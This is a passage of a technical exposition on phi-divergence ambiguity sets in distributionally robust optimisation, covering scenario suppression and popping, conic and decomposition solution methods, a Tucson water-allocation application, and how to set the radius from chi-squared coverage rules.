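Exchanging the arguments of a divergence swaps its ability to suppress scenarios with its ability to pop them, because the adjoint function tφ(1/t) tends to φ∞ as t falls to zero. A symmetric divergence can therefore do both or neither. In the Cressie–Read family, φ(0) is 1/θ for θ > 0 and infinite otherwise, while φ∞ is 1/(1 − θ) for θ < 1 and infinite otherwise, so every member can do at least one, and those with θ between 0 and 1 can do both.

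The classification depends only on φ. Even when φ allows popping, a modeller can forbid it with a separate constraint that admits only distributions on the support of the nominal one. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the literature does this, following Ben-Tal and colleagues.

### When the worst case uses these options

As the radius grows, the ambiguity set may include distributions that suppress a scenario long before the worst-case distribution does so. For decision A, the KL ball first contains a distribution with p₁ = 0 at ρ = log(1/0.4) = 0.92, but the worst-case distribution still gives the first scenario positive weight until ρ = 2.30.

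How scenarios are suppressed depends on the slope of φ at zero. The modified chi-squared function has slope −2 there, so the divergence increases at only a finite rate as the last bit of a scenario's probability is removed. Its conjugate is flat below s = −2, so every scenario with (cᵢ − μ)/λ below −2 gets zero weight. As the radius grows, the scenarios drop to zero weight one at a time, starting with the lowest cᵢ. For A, the first scenario reaches zero at ρ = 3.375 and the second at ρ = 9. At ρ = 5, the worst case is (0, 0.238, 0.762). The variation distance also has a finite slope at zero, and the same scenarios reach zero weight at ρ = 1.2 and ρ = 1.8.

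The Kullback–Leibler function has slope log t, which tends to −∞ as t approaches zero. Its conjugate is therefore never flat, and the worst-case weights stay positive while λ is positive. At ρ = 1.83 they are (0.037, 0.050, 0.913). When λ reaches zero, at ρ = log 10, the weights on all scenarios except the one with the highest cost drop to zero at the same time. The Hellinger distance behaves the same way.

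Popping is more selective, because only the scenario with the highest cost, observed or not, can pop. The dual requires cᵢ ≤ μ + λφ∞ for every scenario, and an unobserved scenario gets no weight if its cost is below that limit. A scenario that pops must therefore be at the limit, so no other scenario can cost more. More directly, a unit of probability on an unobserved scenario uses the same amount of divergence, φ∞, whichever scenario receives it, so placing it on the one with the highest cost raises the expected cost most. If an observed scenario costs even more, raising its probability instead adds more to the expected cost and uses at most φ∞ per unit.

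The most expensive scenario does not always pop. Under the Burg divergence, an unobserved fourth scenario in which A costs 60 gets no weight until ρ exceeds 0.21, about seven times the radius used so far. Until then, raising the probability of the observed scenario that costs 50 increases the expected cost more for the same divergence.

### The electricity-planning experiment

Love and Bayraksan illustrated both effects on APL1P, a test problem in which a planner chooses the capacity of two generators and then runs them after demand and availability are known. The problem has five independent random quantities and 1,280 possible outcomes. They drew six distinct outcomes and treated each as a scenario with one observation, so every qᵢ was 1/6. They set the radii using a large-sample chi-squared rule that aims for 95 per cent coverage of the true distribution. In a last run, they removed the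 observation of scenario 2, the most expensive scenario, which reduced N to 5 and increased the radius.

| Divergence | Scenario 2 observed | ρ | Worst-case cost | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | p₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified chi-squared | yes | 1.845 | 30,735 | 0.1353 | 0.6354 | 0.2293 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | yes | 0.9225 | 30,921 | 0.1050 | 0.7208 | 0.1507 | 0.0052 | 0.0108 | 0.0075 |
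| Burg | yes | 0.9225 | 30,714 | 0.0636 | 0.7751 | 0.0768 | 0.0253 | 0.0308 | 0.0285 |
| Burg | no | 1.107 | 29,775 | 0.1065 | 0.6273 | 0.1311 | 0.0402 | 0.0494 | 0.0455 |

With all six scenarios observed, the worst-case distributions differ considerably, but the costs are within 1 per cent of each other. The modified chi-squared divergence has already suppressed the three lowest-cost scenarios. The Kullback–Leibler divergence leaves 2.4 per cent of the probability on them, and would suppress every scenario except scenario 2 at ρ = log 6 = 1.79. The Burg divergence, which cannot suppress scenarios, leaves 8.5 per cent on them. It gives the lowest worst-case cost of the three divergences, whereas for decision A it gave the highest, so the ranking at a small radius cannot be used to predict the ranking at a large one.

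In the last run, scenario 2 pops to a probability of 0.627, and the cost falls by only 3 per cent. That is a lot of weight for a scenario with no observations, because five draws from the worst-case distribution would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Love and Bayraksan do not give a matching run for a divergence that cannot pop, so the table doesn't show how much the planner would lose by ignoring the missing scenario. It also doesn't give the expected cost of the chosen capacities over all 1,280 outcomes, which one would need to call one divergence better than another.

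### Which class suits which data

Love and Bayraksan advise avoiding divergences that suppress if the scenarios come from high-quality observations, and considering such divergences if the data are poorly sampled or come from opinion. They suggest a divergence that cannot pop if the scenarios are purely observed and there is little theoretical understanding of the problem, and one that can pop if experts have added scenarios of interest to the observed ones.

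The advice on suppression matters less when the sample is large relative to the number of scenarios. Under the modified chi-squared divergence, the worst case suppresses no scenario unless the lowest scenario cost is at least σ/√ρ below the mean. At ρ = 0.0599 this threshold is 4.1 standard deviations, and no scenario of decision A is nearly that far below the mean. In APL1P, with a single observation of each scenario, the threshold is 0.74 standard deviations.

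The advice on popping is harder to accept as it stands, because a costly scenario may be missing from purely observed data by chance. A scenario with probability a is absent from N observations with probability (1 − a)^N. The Burg ball allows an unobserved scenario a probability of up to 1 − e^(−ρ), which is equivalent to requiring (1 − a)^N ≥ e^(−Nρ). With N = 100 and ρ = 0.02996, the right-hand side is 0.05. The ball therefore allows an unobserved scenario a probability of up to about 3 per cent, the highest probability at which a scenario would still be missing from at least one sample in twenty.

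The decision maker does need a defensible list of unobserved scenarios and their costs. Without one, a popped scenario is an invention, and the worst case depends heavily on the cost assigned to it. The advice seems better read as saying that the choice of divergence depends on whether anyone can say what is missing from the sample, and that a purely observed sample with a well-understood range of outcomes is a good case for popping.

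### Conditional value-at-risk and its mixtures

Some divergences take only the values zero and infinity, so the radius has no effect. One example has φ(t) = 0 for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1/(1 − β) and infinity otherwise, with β between 0 and 1. Its ambiguity set consists of all distributions p with pᵢ ≤ qᵢ/(1 − β). The worst case raises probabilities to this cap, starting with the highest-cost scenario, until they sum to one. The expected cost is then the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst fraction 1 − β of costs. For decision A and β = 0.8, the cap is five times qᵢ, the worst-case distribution is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the expected cost is 30.

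Love and Bayraksan give two relatives of this case:

- If φ is zero for t ≥ 1 − β and infinite below, each scenario keeps at least 1 − β of its frequency and the rest goes to the costliest scenario. The worst case is (1 − β) times the mean plus β times the maximum. This divergence can pop but not suppress.
- If φ is zero for 1 − α ≤ t ≤ 1/(1 − β), with α also between 0 and 1, the worst case is (1 − α) times the mean plus α times the conditional value-at-risk at level β/(α(1 − β) + β). This divergence can do neither.

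An equal mixture of the mean and the 80 per cent conditional value-at-risk, for example, keeps each worst-case probability between half and three times the corresponding frequency. For A, the worst-case distribution is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the cost is 19.

These sets respond to different parts of the cost distribution. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) compares ambiguity sets by how fast the worst case rises as the set begins to grow from q alone. For smooth divergences, the rise is proportional to the standard deviation, which counts unusually low costs as much as unusually high ones. For the mixture, each unit of α adds the conditional value-at-risk minus the mean (22 for decision A), so only the spread towards high costs counts. A decision maker who does not want to penalise a decision for sometimes having very low costs has a reason to prefer the mixture.

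All of these worst-case expected costs are coherent risk measures. A coherent risk measure turns an uncertain cost into one number that rises if the cost rises in every scenario, shifts and scales with the cost, and, for the sum of two costs, never exceeds the sum of their separate values. The maximum expected cost over any fixed set of distributions has these properties. Conversely, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) credits Bertsimas and Brown with showing how to construct an ambiguity set from a coherent risk measure. Choosing φ and ρ therefore amounts to choosing an attitude to risk.

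Jin and colleagues model risk aversion with a risk measure, such as conditional value-at-risk, and account separately for doubt about the probabilities by taking that measure's worst case over a phi-divergence set.

Shapiro's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming* examines law invariance for worst cases over sets around a reference distribution. A worst case is law invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the cost under the reference distribution. Popping breaks this property when the reference is q, because two decisions with identical costs throughout the sample can have different worst cases if their costs differ in an unobserved scenario.

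### What one more observation does, and what many do

A risk attitude has no reason to weaken as data accumulate, but a radius set from the sample size does. Love and Bayraksan take ρ = ρ₀/N for a constant ρ₀ and ask when one further observation, of scenario j, lowers the worst-case cost. Let sᵢ = (cᵢ − μ)/λ at the current optimum and a = N/(N + 1). The cost is certain to fall if

Σ qᵢ (φ*)′(asᵢ) · asᵢ > φ*(asⱼ).

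With κ = λ/N, the dual objective is μ + ρ₀κ + κ Σ Nᵢφ*((cᵢ − μ)/(Nκ)). The proof keeps the old decision, μ and κ after the new observation, which gives an upper bound on the new optimal cost. The observation adds the term κφ*(asⱼ) and shrinks every other argument from sᵢ to asᵢ. Since φ* is convex, each φ* term falls by at least (φ*)′(asᵢ)·asᵢ/N. If these falls add up to more than the new term, the cost must drop.

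For several divergences the condition simplifies to one on the ratios rᵢ = pᵢ/qᵢ in the current worst case.

| Divergence | An observation of scenario j lowers the worst-case cost if |
|---|---|
| Burg | rⱼ < N/(N + 1) |
| Chi-squared | Σ qᵢ/rᵢ + √((N + 1)/N) < 2/rⱼ |
| Hellinger | Σ qᵢ√rᵢ + √rⱼ < 2N/(N + 1) |
| Modified chi-squared | rⱼ² + ((N + 1)/N)² < 2 Σ qᵢrᵢ² |

Love and Bayraksan print the chi-squared condition with 2rⱼ on the right, but the derivation gives 2/rⱼ. The printed condition would identify the high-cost scenarios instead of the low-cost ones.

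Under the Burg condition, another observation of a scenario lowers the worst-case cost roughly when the worst case gives that scenario less weight than the sample does. For decision A, the ratios of worst-case weight to sample weight are 0.87, 0.97 and 1.87, and the threshold is 0.990. Another observation of the first scenario lowers A's worst-case cost from 12.25 to 12.14, one of the second lowers it to 12.23, and one of the third raises it to 12.75. The smallest total probability that any distribution in the Burg ball gives to the first two scenarios is 0.81, which is an approximate lower bound on the chance that the next observation will lower the cost.

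The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a further observation to lower the cost. In the APL1P runs, some observations lowered the cost without satisfying the condition. The condition never held for the costliest scenario, where a further observation always raised the cost.

Love and Bayraksan also prove that, with ρ = ρ₀/N, the optimal worst-case cost converges to the optimal cost under the true distribution, and that any limit of the robust decisions is optimal under that distribution. They assume a closed and bounded set of decisions, later-stage problems that always have a solution, and a φ that is zero only at t = 1. In the proof, any p that differs from q by more than a fixed amount in some scenario has a divergence above a positive constant, so the ambiguity set excludes it once ρ₀/N falls below that constant.

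This argument holds for any radius that shrinks to zero, not only at the rate 1/N. The theorem gives no reason to choose one smooth divergence over another, or to prefer any of them to the sample average approximation, which also converges. It does distinguish smooth divergences from the conditional value-at-risk, whose φ is zero over a whole interval. The ambiguity set for this φ never shrinks to q, so the worst case converges to the conditional value-at-risk of the true cost instead of its mean.

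### Matching φ to the tail of the costs

Suppressing and popping describe finite lists of scenarios. If costs have no upper limit, any divergence that can pop gives an infinite worst case, as the Burg ball does. For divergences that cannot pop, the worst case depends on how fast φ grows. In *The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2019) conclude that no single divergence suits every nominal distribution. The worst case may be infinite, or the ambiguity set may exclude plausible models with power-law tails.

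Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, works out how much heavier the tails in a ball can be. Suppose that φ grows like tᵏ for some k > 1, and that the nominal probability of a cost above x falls like x^(−γ). If another distribution has the heavier tail x^(−γ′), its ratio to the nominal one grows like x^(γ−γ′). The k-th power of this ratio has a finite average only if k(γ − γ′) < γ, or equivalently γ′ > γ(k − 1)/k. Any ball of positive radius contains distributions with such values of γ′. For the modified chi-squared divergence, k = 2, so the tail exponent can fall almost to half its nominal value.

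As b becomes small, the conditional value-at-risk of the worst fraction b of costs grows like b^(−1/γ) under the nominal distribution, but Deo proves that its worst case grows roughly like b^(−1/γ) raised to the power k/(k − 1). With γ = 3 and k = 2, going from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 10,000 multiplies the nominal value by about 4.6 and the worst case by about 22. A smaller fixed radius doesn't change this growth rate. For lighter tails, the worst case is larger than the nominal value only by a constant factor, for example √2 for a normal distribution.

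Deo's remedy changes both φ and the centre of the ball. A φ that grows faster than any power, such as e^(t−1) − t, excludes distributions with heavier tails than the nominal one. The conjugate of this example is (1 + s) log(1 + s) for s ≥ 1/e − 1 and −1/e for smaller s, a constant branch that Deo's formula omits. This φ also rules out outcomes that have zero probability at the centre of the ball, so a ball around the empirical distribution would allow no cost above the sample maximum. To build a better centre, Deo keeps the data up to a high quantile and fits a tail beyond it from the largest observations.

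In a numerical test with a radius of 0.1 and a true tail exponent of 3, this construction gave 1.1 times the true conditional value-at-risk at the worst 1 per cent. Half the modified chi-squared divergence, which has the same curvature at 1, gave 1.9 times the true value around the same centre, but only 0.3 times around a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance. The centre therefore mattered at least as much as φ, which fits Kruse and colleagues' warning about the nominal model.

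Deo's assumptions exclude the lognormal distribution, whose tail is neither a power law nor light enough. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, in *A toolkit for robust risk assessment using F-divergences*, construct divergences for lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull models that allow substantial uncertainty without making the worst case infinite.

The drawback of Deo's narrower set is that it depends on the fitted tail. If the estimated exponent is 3.3 and the true one is 3, the true distribution is infinitely far from the centre under e^(t−1) − t, so the set excludes it at every finite radius. The modified chi-squared ball would include it at a large enough radius.

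## Optimising the decision together with the dual variables

The dual formulas give the worst-case cost of one decision at a time. With only A and B to compare, the decision maker can evaluate each in turn, but most problems have infinitely many feasible decisions. Since the dual is already a minimisation, the search over decisions can join it:

min over x, λ ≥ 0 and μ of μ + ρλ + λ Σ qᵢ φ*((cᵢ(x) − μ)/λ).

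This single problem replaces the min-max problem. It is convex in x, λ and μ together if every cᵢ(x) is convex in x and the feasible decisions form a convex set. By the definition of the conjugate, the term for scenario i is

λφ*((cᵢ(x) − μ)/λ) = max over t ≥ 0 of {t(cᵢ(x) − μ) − λφ(t)}.

For any fixed t ≥ 0, tcᵢ(x) is convex in x when cᵢ is, and the remaining terms are linear in λ and μ. A maximum of convex functions is convex. Ben-Tal and colleagues use this argument for costs that are linear in x and extend it to convex ones. If the costs are not convex, as with quantity discounts, the single minimisation is still correct, but a solver may stop at a decision that is only locally best.

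### The problem class for each divergence

To use a standard solver, one introduces a variable zᵢ ≥ λφ*((cᵢ(x) − μ)/λ) for each scenario and minimises μ + ρλ + Σ qᵢzᵢ. The divergence then affects only the constraints on zᵢ. The table assumes that the costs cᵢ(x) and the constraints on x are linear. A second-order cone constraint bounds the length of a vector by a linear expression, and can also express constraints such as w² ≤ uv with u and v non-negative. An exponential cone constraint has the form v·exp(u/v) ≤ w.

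| Divergence | Class | Constraints for scenario i |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | linear | zᵢ ≥ −λ, zᵢ ≥ cᵢ − μ, cᵢ − μ ≤ λ |
| Modified chi-squared | second-order cone | wᵢ² ≤ 4λ(λ + zᵢ), wᵢ ≥ 0, wᵢ ≥ 2λ + cᵢ − μ |
| Chi-squared | second-order cone | yᵢ² ≤ λ(λ + μ − cᵢ), zᵢ ≥ 2λ − 2yᵢ |
| Hellinger | second-order cone | λ² ≤ (λ + zᵢ)(λ + μ − cᵢ) |
| Kullback–Leibler | exponential cone | λ exp((cᵢ − μ)/λ) ≤ λ + zᵢ |
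| Burg | exponential cone | λ exp(−zᵢ/λ) ≤ λ + μ − cᵢ |

The J-divergence needs one constraint of each exponential kind per scenario. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that the constraints for the Kullback–Leibler, Burg and J-divergences have a self-concordant barrier, instead of using cones. This barrier is a penalty function whose curvature changes slowly enough for interior-point methods to finish in polynomial time.

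Van Parys and colleagues write the Burg ball with m exponential cones, then give a second form for solvers that accept only second-order cones. The second form uses the Nth root of the likelihood condition that defines the ball:

(Π pᵢ^Nᵢ)^(1/N) ≥ e^(−(ρ + H(q))), with H(q) = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The left side is the geometric mean of N numbers, in which pᵢ appears Nᵢ times. A solver can represent it as a tree of pairwise geometric means, each expressed by a second-order cone constraint v ≤ √(ab). The tree needs a number of constraints and extra variables proportional to N.

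That count is higher than necessary when scenarios repeat, because a pair of equal numbers needs no constraint. If equal numbers are adjacent, about m log₂ N cones are enough. In the running example, the counts 60, 30 and 10 reduce to 6, 3 and 1, and six cones are enough.

Both forms give the worst distribution for a fixed decision x. To optimise x as well, we can apply the same construction to the dual formula. The problem is then to minimise α − e^(−ρ)g over x, α and g, where g is at most the geometric mean of the gaps α − cᵢ(x), with each gap repeated Nᵢ times.

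### Decomposition for two-stage problems

In a two-stage problem, the decision maker chooses x now and makes further decisions once the scenario is known. The cost is f(x) + hᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the optimal value of a linear programme for scenario i. Writing all m programmes into one conic problem can make it too large to solve. Love and Bayraksan adapt Benders decomposition, which solves the scenario programmes separately and passes their results to a small master problem as linear inequalities, or cuts. The master problem is

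min over x, λ ≥ 0, μ and θ of f(x) + μ + ρλ + θ,

where θ stands for the nonlinear sum λ Σ qᵢφ*((hᵢ(x) − μ)/λ), and the cuts bound it from below. Each round has four steps.

1. Solve the master problem for a trial point. Its optimal value is a lower bound on the robust cost.
2. Solve the m scenario programmes at the trial x. Each gives hᵢ and, from its dual solution, a linear function ℓᵢ that touches hᵢ at the trial x and never exceeds it.
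3. If the divergence can pop scenarios and some hᵢ exceeds μ + λφ∞, add the feasibility cut μ + λφ∞ ≥ ℓᵢ(x), and raise μ until every scenario satisfies the limit.
4. Compute sᵢ = (hᵢ − μ)/λ and pᵢ = qᵢ(φ*)′(sᵢ), and add an objective cut. The true objective at this point is an upper bound, and the algorithm stops when the two bounds are close.

After simplification, the objective cut is

θ ≥ Σ pᵢ(ℓᵢ(x) − μ) − λI(p, q).

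Adding μ + ρλ to the right side gives the Lagrangian used to derive the dual, evaluated at one p. Each cut therefore adds one candidate distribution to the master problem.

For decision A with the KL ball, the trial values λ = 50 and μ = 8 give p = (0.511, 0.312, 0.232). These weights sum to 1.055 and have a divergence of 0.070, more than twice the radius of 0.02996. The resulting cut, 14.70 − 0.055μ − 0.040λ, is a bound on the worst-case cost. It falls as either multiplier rises, so the next master problem raises both, towards their optimal values of μ = 9.81 and λ = 69.8. With this cut alone, it would raise them without limit. Love and Bayraksan confine each step to a box, which they enlarge threefold or shrink to a quarter depending on how well the cuts have predicted the cost.

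All the problems in this scheme are linear, even though the dual is nonlinear. The printed algorithm needs a correction because it computes the lower bound from the true value of the nonlinear sum, when only θ from the master problem gives a valid lower bound.

*Two-Stage Likelihood Robust Linear Program with Application to Water Allocation under Uncertainty* (Love and Bayraksan, 2013) gives an earlier version for the Burg ball alone. It includes a second stopping test, which checks that the recovered probabilities sum to one within a tolerance, because a nearly optimal cost does not guarantee accurate probabilities.

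Small values of λ cause numerical problems, especially for the KL ball, whose worst case at λ = 0 suppresses all but the highest-cost scenarios. In double precision, eˢ overflows once s reaches about 710. Love and Bayraksan recommend keeping λ above zero and checking λ = 0 separately. They also cap s, using the bound pᵢ/qᵢ ≤ 1/min qᵢ. For the running example the cap is log 10 = 2.30, far below the overflow point. They warn that the cap makes the divergence behave as if it could pop scenarios, so the modeller must remove any scenario with qᵢ = 0 that is truly impossible.

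### Water allocation in Tucson

*Data-Driven Water Allocation under Climate Uncertainty* (Love, Park and Bayraksan, 2018) uses the algorithm to plan the water supply of a growing area in southeast Tucson, Arizona. The model has 60 nodes and 100 pipes or canals in each year from 2014 to 2050. The first stage covers 2014–2016, and the second covers the remaining 34 years. Any shortage costs $800 per acre-foot, the price of water bought from outside.

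The 6,144 scenarios combine two population forecasts, two models of water use per person, six climate models, four paths for greenhouse gas concentrations and 64 sequences of Colorado River allocations. The first four factors have equal weights, and the weights for the river allocations come from simulations of the water level in Lake Mead. Standard software failed on the full problem because of its size.

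The planners also considered a plant that treats wastewater for non-drinking uses and an addition that purifies the water to drinking quality. The table gives the worst-case operating cost in millions of dollars, at radii for which the ambiguity set has a nominal 95 per cent probability of containing the true distribution.

| Facilities | Modified chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler | Burg |
|---|---|---|---|
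| None | 326.79 | 329.33 | 329.99 |
| Treatment plant | 311.63 | 314.01 | 314.78 |
| Plant and purification | 285.48 | 287.69 | 288.09 |

The plant alone saves about $15 million and both facilities together save about $42 million, whichever divergence the planner uses. The plant would cost $55 million to build and the two together $119 million, so neither option pays for itself at a shortage price of $800 per acre-foot. The plant alone would break even at $4,550 per acre-foot, and the two together at $1,866. Under the nominal distribution, the probability that the total shortage stays below 200,000 acre-feet is 0.47 with no new facilities, 0.52 with the plant and 0.77 with both.

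Demand affected the worst-case weights far more than climate did. The modified chi-squared worst case suppressed scenarios with low population and low use per person, while the KL worst case suppressed none. The worst-case weights of the climate models and concentration paths stayed within 5 per cent of equal weights. The 2013 study, with only four scenarios, had similarly found that cost depended strongly on demand and weakly on river supply.

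Raising the nominal coverage from 90 to 99 per cent increased the costs by less than 0.2 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the plan is robust to the choice of radius, because the radius hardly changed. Love and colleagues set N equal to the number of scenarios, and with N = m = 6,144 the chi-squared rule gives a KL radius of 0.511 at 90 per cent and 0.521 at 99 per cent. The "observations" are also combinations of projections rather than a sample, and some count as only 0.02 of an observation. The coverage levels therefore have no sampling interpretation, and the radius is better read as a modelling choice. The cost table has no entry for the nominal distribution, so it does not show how much robustness adds to the costs.

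*A multistage distributionally robust optimization approach to water allocation under climate uncertainty* (Park and Bayraksan, 2023) extends the method to decisions that are revised several times. It uses a separate ambiguity set for the conditional distribution at each node of a scenario tree.

### Gradients from small batches

Benders decomposition solves every scenario in every round. With millions of observations, stochastic gradient descent requires less computation because it estimates the gradient from a small random batch at each step. If the objective is an average over observations, the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. But the one-variable KL formula contains λ log Σ qᵢ exp(cᵢ/λ), the logarithm of an average, and the expected logarithm of a batch average is lower than the logarithm of the full average.

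For decision A at λ = 69.8, the full term is 9.81. Estimates of it from random batches average 8.00 with one observation per batch, 8.76 with two and about 9.57 with ten. With one observation, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the plain cost, so a method that uses single observations minimises the ordinary sample average for any λ. For larger batches of size n, the average shortfall is about λv/(2n), where v is the variance of exp(c/λ) divided by its squared mean. The shortfall grows quickly as λ falls. At λ = 10, the full term is 27.9, but estimates from batches of ten average only 21.7, because a third of the batches don't include the expensive scenario.

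Multilevel sampling removes the bias without using a large batch at every step. It adds a random correction to the gradient of a small batch. To form the correction, it draws a level j with probability proportional to 2^(−1.5j), takes a batch 2ʲ times as large, and subtracts the average gradient of the batch's two halves from the gradient of the whole. It then divides the difference by the probability of drawing level j. On average, the correction equals the difference between the full-sample gradient and the small-batch gradient. For a smooth objective, the squared differences between the whole batch and its halves shrink like 4^(−j), so the variance stays finite, as does the expected number of observations per step.

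For accuracy ε on a convex problem, multilevel sampling reduces the total number of gradient evaluations from about 1/ε³ to about 1/ε². Plain stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, and with ordinary batches each step needs a batch size of order 1/ε to keep the bias below ε. Levy, Carmon, Duchi and Sidford (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analysed both approaches for conditional value-at-risk and chi-squared sets, and proved bounds on the number of gradient evaluations that do not depend on the sample size.

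Two simpler methods avoid the bias. The first keeps μ as a variable, since the two-variable dual is an average over observations. Its gradient is noisy, however, because exp((cᵢ − μ)/λ) can be enormous when μ is too low or λ is small. The second fixes λ. The term ρλ is then constant and the logarithm is increasing, so the best decision minimises Σ qᵢ exp(cᵢ(x)/λ), which is again an average.

### Fixing the radius or fixing the penalty

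Fixing λ changes the problem. The decision maker no longer limits the divergence but charges for it:

min over x of max over p of Σ pᵢcᵢ(x) − λD(p‖q).

The worst-case distribution for a decision still has pᵢ proportional to qᵢ exp(cᵢ(x)/λ), and its divergence from q is the radius that λ implies. This follows from the first-order condition for λ that Ben-Tal and colleagues derive. The implied radius is roughly σ²/(2λ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the decision's cost, so it is larger for riskier decisions. At λ = 69.8 it is 0.02996 for A and zero for B. Doubling A's costs raises it to 0.154, whereas a fixed radius does not depend on the units of cost.

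Fixing the radius ρ and fixing the penalty λ can lead to different decisions even when the two values seem to match. At ρ = 0.02996, A's worst-case cost is 11.90 and the decision maker chooses B. The optimal multiplier for A at that radius is 69.8. With λ fixed at that value, A's penalised cost is only 9.81 and the decision maker chooses A. The decision maker chooses B only when λ falls below about 45.7.

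If the decision maker can also divide the activity between A and B, the optimal choice under a fixed radius is all A when ρ is below 0.0183 and all B when it is above. Under a fixed penalty λ, the optimal choice is a mixture with a share of λ/86.8 in A, for any λ up to 86.8. At λ = 69.8 the share is 80 per cent. Halving λ halves the share, but the implied radius stays at 0.0183, so a lower penalty does not necessarily mean a larger radius once the decision adjusts.

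A solver for the penalised problem can still find the decision for a given radius. It solves the problem for several values of λ, adds λρ to each optimal value and keeps the decision with the smallest total. The total is convex in λ, so this is a one-dimensional convex search. In the mixture example, the total is 11 + (0.02996 − 0.0183)λ for λ up to 86.8. It falls to its minimum of 11 as λ approaches zero, and the share of A also goes to zero, which matches the fixed-radius solution.

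If N grows while the frequencies stay the same, a fixed λ gives the same decision and the same implied radius. For that radius to shrink like 1/N, λ has to grow roughly in proportion to √N.

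## Setting the radius so that the set contains the true distribution

The usual way to choose ρ is to treat the ambiguity set as a confidence set. The decision maker accepts a small probability α of missing the true distribution, and makes the set large enough to contain it in a fraction 1 − α of repeated samples. (This α has nothing to do with the dual variable in the Burg formula.) Ben-Tal and colleagues use the rule

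ρ = (φ''(1)/(2N)) · χ²,

where χ² is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of m − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. Statisticians use the same quantile to test how well a proposed distribution fits a set of counts.

In the running example, m = 3 and N = 100, and the 95 per cent quantile is 5.991. For the KL and Burg balls φ''(1) = 1, so ρ = 5.991/200 = 0.02996. The radius is twice as large for the two chi-squared divergences and half as large for Hellinger. With two degrees of freedom the quantile equals 2 log(1/α), so the KL and Burg radius is log(1/α)/N.

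At this radius, A's worst-case cost is 11.90 over the KL ball and 12.25 over the Burg ball, so the decision maker chooses B. The choice would be the same at coverages somewhat below 95 per cent, because A's worst-case cost passes 11 at a nominal coverage of about 80 per cent for the Burg ball, 84 per cent for the KL ball and 88 per cent for the modified chi-squared ball.

### Why the smooth divergences share one rule

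Write p⁰ for the true distribution. The sampling errors qᵢ − p⁰ᵢ shrink like 1/√N, so in a large sample every ratio p⁰ᵢ/qᵢ is close to 1 and the second-order expansion of φ applies:

(2N/φ''(1)) · I(p⁰, q) ≈ N Σ (p⁰ᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ.

The omitted terms are of order N^(−3/2), so they vanish as N grows, even after multiplication by 2N. Replacing qᵢ with p⁰ᵢ in the denominator also makes no difference in the limit, and it turns the right-hand side into Pearson's goodness-of-fit statistic.

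The limit of that statistic follows from the scaled errors uᵢ = √N(qᵢ − p⁰ᵢ)/√p⁰ᵢ. These errors are approximately normal, and they satisfy Σ √p⁰ᵢ uᵢ = 0 because the frequencies and the probabilities both sum to one. This linear restriction confines u to a space of m − 1 dimensions, where it is approximately a vector of independent standard normal variables. In the limit, its squared length therefore has the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever p⁰ is.

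The radius depends on the choice of divergence only through φ''(1). Exchanging the divergence's arguments leaves φ''(1) unchanged, so the KL and Burg balls have the same radius. Jin and colleagues make the same point about the two argument orders, but they print the smoothness condition as φ''(1) > 1, which would exclude both balls. The correct condition is φ''(1) > 0, with φ twice continuously differentiable near 1.

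The variation distance fails this condition because its φ has a corner at 1. The distance Σ |p⁰ᵢ − qᵢ| shrinks like 1/√N instead of 1/N, and after rescaling it tends to a sum of absolute values of correlated normal variables. The quantiles of that sum depend on p⁰, so no single table of quantiles is valid for every true distribution.

### One set, every decision

If the ambiguity set contains p⁰, the true expected cost of a decision cannot exceed its worst-case cost, because p⁰ is one of the distributions in the maximum. This holds for all decisions at once. With probability of about 1 − α, therefore,

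Σ p⁰ᵢcᵢ(x) ≤ max over p in P(ρ) of Σ pᵢcᵢ(x) for every x.

The bound therefore holds for the decision that the optimisation selects, even though the selection used the same data, so it avoids the optimizer's curse. The smallest worst-case cost is also an upper bound on the lowest cost achievable if p⁰ were known.

The argument does not use the form of the costs, so the guarantee still holds if the decision maker adds new options or changes the prices after seeing the data. This generality requires a wide margin. For a single decision, the worst case lies about √5.991 = 2.45 standard errors above the sample mean, whereas a bound for one decision fixed in advance needs only the quantile with one degree of freedom.

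### Small samples and parametric models

The chi-squared limit holds as N grows with p⁰ fixed, but it can be a poor approximation when some scenario is rare. Suppose there are 100 observations and two scenarios, one with probability 0.02. The nominal 95 per cent Burg ball excludes the true distribution if the rare scenario never occurs (probability 13.3 per cent) or occurs at least six times (probability 1.5 per cent), so its actual coverage is 85 per cent.

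Ben-Tal and colleagues propose a correction from Pardo's book on divergence statistics, which shifts and rescales the statistic so that its mean and variance match those of the chi-squared distribution up to order 1/N. In terms of the radius, it replaces χ² by γ + √δ · χ², where γ tends to 0 and δ to 1 as N grows. For the Burg ball, the size of the effect is easy to see from the mean of the statistic 2N·D(q‖p⁰), which is approximately

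m − 1 + (Σ 1/p⁰ᵢ − 1)/(6N).

With probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and N = 100, the mean of the scaled divergence is about 2.023 instead of its limiting value of 2. Scaling the radius by the same factor raises it only from 0.02996 to 0.0303. At N = 10 the increase would be about 12 per cent.

In the example with the rare scenario, the same scaling raises the radius by 8 per cent, just enough for the ball to contain the true distribution when the rare scenario is missing from the sample. Coverage therefore rises from 85 to 98 per cent. But the formula needs the unknown probabilities. If the decision maker uses the observed frequencies instead, the formula breaks down in exactly the samples where the rare scenario is missing, because 1/qᵢ is then infinite.

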